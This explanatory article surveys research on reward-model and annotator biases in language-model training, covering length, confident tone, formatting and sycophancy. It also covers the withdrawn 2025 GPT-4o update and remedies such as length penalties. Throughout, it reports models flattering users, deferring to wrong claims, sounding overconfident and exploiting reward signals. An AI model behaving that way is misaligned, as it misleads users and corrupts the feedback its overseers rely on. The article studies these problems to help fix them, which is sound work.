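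### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured this effect on three datasets: WebGPT's comparisons, Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and conversations in which a model had written deliberately better and worse replies. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on each.

| Measure (2023) | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
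| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Average answer before and after reinforcement learning, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, the researchers compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. For WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, the trained models won about as often as before.

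Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour long answers themselves. But length alone does not explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, their picks won only 48% of the time on WebGPT's questions, although these were longer than the answers from length-only training. The researchers suspect that during that training, the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive.

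People still tend to choose longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer of two chat answers won 72% of 999 decisive human votes. Better content may account for some of those wins, because the models that people rated highest also tended to write the longest answers. Formatting accounts for some too. When the researchers estimated the effects of several features together, list items and bold text both had larger coefficients than length.

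Some newer reward models have the opposite bias and can score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired each wrong answer with a correct one, then with a padded version of the same correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, picked it less often.

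### Confident tone

Annotators can miss errors in an answer that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark responses for ten kinds of error, while others rated the same responses for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models respond either authoritatively or cautiously. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in the assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. (The cautious responses were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

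Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and quality. This does not show that an assertive tone caused the higher quality ratings, because good answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a lot of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality, but they call their evidence that such training increases assertiveness preliminary.

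Recent reward models clearly show this bias. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, but all five models scored the confident version higher. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%. Training on such rewards can encourage a model to sound confident when it is unsure.

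### Formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removed one kind of formatting from a response and had judges choose between the two versions. A judge that ignored formatting would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75%, and the one with a list 75.75%.

Very little data can create such a bias. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs without bold text or lists, then added pairs that differed only in that the preferred answer had the formatting. When these made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Answering models trained with these rewards then used more bold text and lists, but so did one trained with the reward model that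 had seen none of the added pairs.

Formatting can also make an answer better, since numbered steps are easier to follow than a paragraph. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site where people compare chatbots. Bold text and varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning, but we can't tell from votes alone whether readers found the formatted answers clearer or were just impressed by them.

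A more direct test is to ask people about the same controlled changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Preference models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. But people liked lists too, and reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed on more than half of the pairs.

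When only one of two answers in the training data used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn a small imbalance like this into a strong preference that most people do not share.

### Agreement with the user

Models also learn sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When the researchers replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

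"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether annotators had encouraged sycophancy. It used GPT-4 to label 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, then used these features to predict which response annotators had preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

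In another test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts.

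Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs to hear a reservation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 for Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

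One exception was Community Alignment, where the gap was −2.3 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, compared with 23.4 on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena's voters choose between answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study of differing values. Who compares the answers, and why, may therefore matter as much as any general human liking for flattery.

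Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

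These models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. Strong models now write many of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. If those models learned flattery from preference labels, their examples could pass it on to a new model before it is trained on any preference pairs. But the base models were already fairly sycophantic before any fine-tuning, so that cannot be the whole explanation.

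Reward models don't remove the problem. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The five reward models favored the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

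OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

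An extra signal, such as clicks, can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one even when the main reward favours the candid one. In an invented example, a user shares a weak business plan. The main reward gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the click signal gives them 0 and 1.5. If the click signal has a weight of 0.5, the candid answer wins by 2 to 1.75. With a weight of 1, the flattering answer wins by 2.5 to 2.

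The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it rewarded some of the same behaviour as the training. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it.

To limit the damage, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt over the following weekend. The system prompt is the set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. Restoring the previous version of the model took about another day.

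The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the update. OpenAI changed how it would apply and test that principle. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and announced an optional early trial for some users. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user metrics look good.

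OpenAI did not publish how much each change contributed, so the effect of the clicks alone is unclear from this episode. It also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a related effect in 14 models. Putting a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Better preference labels would not necessarily prevent this, because the extra agreement comes from what the model reads about the user during the conversation.

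### What the remedies remove

A developer can subtract points for length during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

As the length penalty λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. With λ at 8, the penalty for a ten-token hedge is 0.8 points, which discourages the model from admitting doubt. The penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy.

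Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. None gave enough evidence that its method had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained model's own answers, because a test on a fixed set of answers can miss such a shift.

Length-controlled scoring adjusts for answer length during evaluation and leaves training unchanged. The method in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) predicts a judge's choice from the model, the question and the difference in length between the two answers, then estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

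The correction can also go too far. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares its results with human judgements of three sets of GPT-4 answers.

| Type of answer | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Improved quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

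In all three rows, the uncorrected judge's results were closer to people's. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and the correction removes part of that advantage too. Comparing each answer with a reference of similar length instead brought the judge's results within about one point of people's. Neither method corrects for bold text or a confident tone.

Labeling each quality separately reduces the reward for some unrequested features. Zhang and colleagues tested ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately, and found almost no preference for lists, which it chose 50.5% of the time. It still chose bold text 98% of the time. Separate labels also depend on annotators judging each quality independently, and Hosking's crowdworkers let tone affect their answers even when asked directly about factual errors.

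Another approach is to balance the training pairs so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer loses as often as it wins. For Stack Exchange, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. Singhal and colleagues trained a model with this reward, and it wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinarily trained one 57% of the time. For WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model's accuracy was only 52.6%, and for the conversations the correlation with length barely fell. Balancing stops length from predicting which answer wins, but the reward model still has to learn a better predictor from the remaining data.

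Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer exaggerated one feature, such as vagueness or length. Disagreement between reward models and people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the original reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. Developers should therefore compare a model's preference for a feature with people's before training the model to avoid it.

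Written reasons can reveal that annotators are choosing for length or tone, but there is little evidence that giving reasons changes their choices. Annotators in the same study had to justify their choices in the sycophancy comparisons and still chose the flattering answer about half the time, though the study had no comparison group that chose without giving reasons. Training on the reasons may not fix the problem either, since Nvidia's reward model did slightly worse when trained to write them out.

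Sycophancy has been the hardest of these biases to remove. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the preference model scored. This made the selected answers less sycophantic, but it worked much less well than using a judge that always recognized the truthful answer.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from inside reward models. Before calculating a score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for, say, padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of the bias. They then removed the part of each answer's list that lay along that direction. This reduced the biases against hedging and for or against longer answers, while average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test fell by less than one point. When the same method made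 reward models side less often with users who were wrong, it also caused problems, such as making the models side less often with users who were right.
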